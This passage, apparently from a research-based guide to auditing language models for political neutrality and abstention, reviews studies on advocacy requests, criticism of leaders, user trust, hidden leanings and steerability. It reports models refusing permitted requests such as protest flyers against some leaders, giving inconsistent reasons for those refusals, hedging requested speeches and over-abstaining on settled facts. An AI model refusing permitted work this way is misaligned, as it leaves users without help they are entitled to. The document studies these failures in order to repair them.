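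The models argued mainly against a proposal 97–99% of the time when the prompt called it a bad idea, but mainly for it only 83–93% of the time when the prompt called it a good idea. The proposals come from both the left and the right, so this gap isn't an obvious political bias. It may be related to chatbots' preference for existing policies, since most of the proposals call for a change.

Refusals account for little of the shortfall. OpenAI's model failed to support the proposal in nearly 17% of the "good idea" prompts but refused fewer than 1% of them. In the other failures, it wrote something balanced or opposed, so a developer who counted only refusals would miss most of the failures.

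A model can also write the requested speech but fill it with counterarguments. Phan and colleagues found that, when asked for one side on Anthropic's paired prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro volunteered opposing views 27% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 42% of the time. The researchers' own training reduced refusals from 4% to 0%, while the rate of opposing views rose slightly, from 39% to 43%. A developer can make the same comparison before and after abstention training.

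#### Criticising leaders and governments

A request for a flyer against a president is an advocacy request, so the model should treat it the same way whoever the president is. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows that many models don't. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

In March 2026, the Board sent seven prompts to ten models from six companies. Two prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for material about violence. The targets were leaders, public offices, institutions and governments in ten places, five that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It ran each prompt five times in English and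 collected 13,524 answers.

The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The table shows the rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
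| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models' explanations for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, and in one reply it wrote that it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country". Yet it made all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

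Speech laws can't fully explain the pattern. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The model may have refused more often because Taiwan's status is disputed. If so, abstention training could make the problem worse by teaching a model to be cautious whenever a prompt mentions a sensitive subject.

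Some caution is reasonable because the flyer in the prompt is for a protest in Thailand. The user may be there, and people in Thailand can go to prison for insulting the king. But a model can warn the user about the law and still write the flyer.

The models declined to answer the opinion questions 41% of the time for both groups of places. This figure includes abstentions, because the Oversight Board counted a balanced answer without a "yes" or "no" as a refusal. When the models did answer, they were more likely to tell users to support the permissive governments, and less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Their reluctance to endorse protest doesn't necessarily show sympathy for the restrictive governments, because the models often cited the danger to protesters.

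A developer can repeat this test with its own list of leaders, including rivals from the same country. The developer should compare how willing the model is to criticize each leader and how good its evidence is. The criticism doesn't have to be equally harsh, because leaders' records differ.

#### Practical advice

Much less evidence exists on practical advice that touches politics, so a developer will probably have to write its own test. A gun owner might ask how to take a rifle legally through another state, and a pregnant woman might ask where she can legally get an abortion. Both need to know the law and the practical steps, not the political debate.

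A woman who asks "Should I have an abortion?" is asking about her own life, not about what the law should be, so a list of arguments for and against legal abortion would be a poor answer. The model should help her think through her circumstances and values.

Over-abstention could affect many people. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a study by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, estimated that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots to find political information in the week before the 2024 election. It also found that people learned about as much from chatbots as from searching the web. They would learn less from a model that treated factual questions about politics as matters of opinion.

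### How users react

People seem to like balanced answers but not refusals. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, participants gave high approval scores to 42% of balanced answers and low scores to 4%. The figures were 37% and 7% for the models' default answers, and 34% and 14% for one-sided ones. Participants praised the balanced answers more often than the default ones for their impartiality and respectful tone, but less often for being clear and concise. Developers should therefore keep abstentions short.

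Other studies found that people like balance. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes ratings of 24 models by about 10,000 Americans. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. In a small experiment for *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people gave a balanced chatbot an average trust score of 5.49, compared with 5.17 for one that agreed with them and 4.56 for one that opposed them.

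In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were slightly less satisfied with a system that sometimes declined to answer, even with an explanation, than with one that always answered. They also didn't take the refusals as a sign that the system's other answers were more accurate. The system declined because it lacked knowledge, so the results may not apply to political questions. But they are a reason not to assume that abstaining will make users trust the model's factual answers.

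A reputation for bias can make a model less persuasive when it states facts. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less effective at correcting the belief when the researchers first told people it was biased against their party. Consistent abstention might help a model avoid this reputation, though the experiment did not test that.

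User approval is a poor measure of success. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from GPT-4o. They did better with politically biased versions than with neutral ones, but they trusted the biased versions too little and the neutral ones too much. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* describes a chatbot that showed both mainstream and alternative headlines about climate change. A model could win trust in the same way by abstaining on settled questions, so higher satisfaction wouldn't prove that the training worked.

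### Looking for a leaning behind the abstention

A model may decline to say whether abortion should be legal and still prefer essays that favour one side. This matters if a teacher uses the model to mark essays or an editor uses it to choose letters for publication. A developer can test for such a leaning by making the model choose, judge or write, but each test can produce results that look like a leaning but have another cause.

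#### Making the model choose

In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues compared what 24 models said they valued with what they chose. The researchers measured stated preferences by asking the models which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, mattered more. They measured revealed preferences with 3,000 dilemmas, each a choice between two actions that served different values. They ran both tests with and without two neutral options, "equal preference" and "depends".

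When the neutral options were available, models used them in 48–100% of the stated comparisons. The researchers then ranked 16 values by how often each model preferred them, leaving out the neutral replies, and compared this ranking with the one from the dilemmas. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is 16. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both parts, ρ was about 0.2, which means that a value's two ranks typically differed by about six places. When the model could stay neutral in the stated comparisons, ρ rose to about 0.7, and the typical difference fell to about four places.

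The preferences this model expressed without being forced to choose therefore predicted its choices fairly well, while many of those it expressed only when forced were probably weak or random. A single forced choice is poor evidence of a hidden preference, because the model has to pick something. When the dilemmas also included the neutral options, many models chose them so often that the few remaining choices were weak evidence of their values, and ρ fell to around zero or below.

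The dilemmas concerned general values, not political issues. A developer could adapt the test by forcing a model to choose between options in many wordings of the same political question. If the choice changes with the order of the options or with which side "yes" supports, it probably reflects the format. If the model picks the same political side every time, a leaning is more likely.

#### Making the model judge

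*Arbiters of Ambivalence* compared models' neutrality when writing answers and when judging arguments. As judges, the models compared two opposing arguments side by side, scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, or picked the winner of a debate. A judge counted as neutral if it declared a tie or gave both sides the same score. The table shows the results for three models from 2024 on 100 questions from the ProCon debate website.

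| Model | Neutral answer | Tie, side by side | Same score, separately | Tie, after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 32% | 17% |

The first column probably overstates how often the models would abstain in conversation, because the prompt offered a neutral option. Without that option, GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 94% to 78%.

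The drop from the first column to the others has a simpler explanation than hidden opinions. A tie requires two equally good arguments, and one may just be better than the other. A judge with no leaning could pick the left-wing argument half the time and the right-wing one half the time, and never declare a tie.

Removing the arguments doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-4o scored the bare answers "yes" and "no" separately, it gave them equal scores on 95% of the ProCon questions. But it gave nearly every answer a 1 for being too short, so the equal scores aren't evidence of neutrality either.

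A better test would count how often the model prefers each side's essay. A developer could collect 100 pairs of opposing essays that readers from both camps consider equally good, and show each pair to the model in both orders. If the model has no leaning, each side should win about 50 pairs, and chance would rarely take either side below 40 or above 60. The developer should also run this test on any model that judges answers during training, since a biased judge can pass its leaning on to the model being trained.

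#### Making the model write

The Chalmers study can also show what models write when the prompt doesn't call the proposal good or bad. The table counts the issues, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts were neutral or argued only in favour.

| Model | Mostly neutral | Mostly only in favour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini | 43 | 27 |
| Claude | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 |
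| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 |
| Grok | 9 | 50 |

The models may have written these favourable texts because they were following the prompts, so the texts don't show that the models support the proposals. The supposedly neutral prompts still put each proposal in its positive form, for example by requesting an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

Comparing models on the same prompts is more informative. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), Grok's texts averaged −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five models averaged 0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok averaged 1.92 and the others 0.79. The first proposal is progressive and the second conservative, so a habit of agreeing with the prompt can't explain why Grok was more conservative on both. This is good evidence that Grok leans to the right of the other models on this subject,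 but it doesn't show which of them, if any, is neutral.

The university announced the results in October 2026 under the headline *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026). But texts can average near the middle without being neutral. GPT was the only model whose texts were mostly neutral on more than half of the issues.

The comparison with political parties has a similar problem. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also scored every party's position on each issue as −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that always wrote neutral texts would score 0, so it would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, regardless of its politics.

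The researchers have not yet finished checking their LLM judge against human labels. They tested each prompt without any earlier conversation and plan to study the effect of a user's history next.

#### Hiding the cue

A model may abstain only when a prompt looks like a political test. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) studied a similar problem with race and gender in *Moral Safety in LLMs*. They gave 14 models dilemmas about a person and either stated the person's identity or hid it in a logic puzzle the model had to solve. With the hardest puzzles, decisions against the person rose by 4.4 percentage points, while decisions in the person's favour rose by 0.9 points.

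The shift remained when the researchers counted only correctly solved puzzles, so mistakes about identity don't explain it. The extra work of solving a puzzle might have affected the decisions, but it isn't clear why that would mostly hurt the person. The effect also varied by model, and three models, including GPT-4o, shifted the other way.

A developer could test for leftover leanings by hiding a political question inside an ordinary task, such as choosing which of two letters about rent control a newspaper should print, or summarising a council debate on rent control in one sentence. If the model abstains when asked about rent control but keeps choosing letters from the same side, it still has a leaning.

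### Whether the model can still represent other views

A model that abstains by default still needs to be able to explain how a libertarian or a socialist would see rent control. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that one-sided training can damage this ability, which they call steerability.

Researchers trained three models to always favour the same side in everyday decisions that set one cultural value against another, such as individualism against collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to.

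The models rarely refused to take the other side. More often, they could no longer tell which answer matched that side's values. Some models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its answers in multiple-choice tests, but this ability later declined too. A developer should therefore use both multiple-choice and written-argument tests, and also test recognition, for example by asking which of two passages a supporter of gun control would agree with.

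The damage was largely reversible. When Dierking and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to recognise which answer matched which value, its recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%. The model mostly kept the default it had learned earlier.

These experiments trained models to take a side, so abstention training might have a different effect. It could do less damage if every target answer explains the case for each side well, because the model would still be trained to distinguish them. It could do more damage if the target answers are bare refusals or repeat the same two arguments.

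Dierking and colleagues also suggest a way to keep several views in a model's default answers. The developer chooses a target share q(s) for each view s. If ordinary training would produce that view with probability p(s), the new method aims for a share proportional to

p(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target counts. If ordinary training would produce one side 95% of the time, the target is an even split and α is 0.5, the result is about 81% to 19%. This keeps the less common view from disappearing, but it isn't abstention. Each user could still get a verdict, and two users who asked the same question could get opposite ones.

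### Failures and likely repairs

Most of the repairs in this table are inferred from related research, and few have been tested directly on contested questions. Repairing one failure can also cause another. For instance, adding examples of abstention may fix the model's answers to loaded questions but make it abstain on settled facts. The developer should therefore rerun the whole audit after each change.

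| Failure | Symptom | Test that reveals it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to wording | Abstains on a neutral question but answers a loaded or yes-or-no version | The same question in many wordings, judged by the lowest abstention rate | Add examples of the wordings that fail, and test on new kinds |
| Giving in to pressure | Takes a side after the second or third request | Scripted conversations, with every turn labelled | Add longer conversations in which the model keeps declining and stays helpful |
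| Mirroring | The verdict follows the user's politics | The same question from users with opposing views | Consistency training that starts from checked abstentions |
| Bare refusal | Gives no verdict and no information | Separate counts of refusals and abstentions | Reward the quality of the arguments |
| Over-abstention on facts | Says that people disagree about a settled question | Settled questions from users who reject the answer | Add contrast cases with plain answers |
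| Unequal advocacy | Writes a strong speech for one side and a weak or hedged one for the other | Opposed pairs of requests, with a score for each side | Reward the weaker speech for improving |
| Uneven criticism | Criticises one leader but refuses to criticise another | The same request about many leaders and countries | Add matched examples that cover the leaders it refuses to criticise |
| Poor practical advice | Describes the debate when the user needs the law or the next step | Practical questions from people on both sides | Add contrast cases with specific advice |
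| Slanted balance | Gives no verdict but uses better evidence or kinder words for one side | Ratings by people from both camps | Reward balance as well as abstention |
| Leaning in other tasks | Abstains when asked but prefers one side's essays or letters | Equally good opposing texts, with a count of which side wins | Train on balanced judging examples, or keep the model away from political judging |
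| Loss of steerability | Cannot recognise or argue for some views | Recognition questions and requests to argue from a given view | Train the model to match answers with the views behind them |
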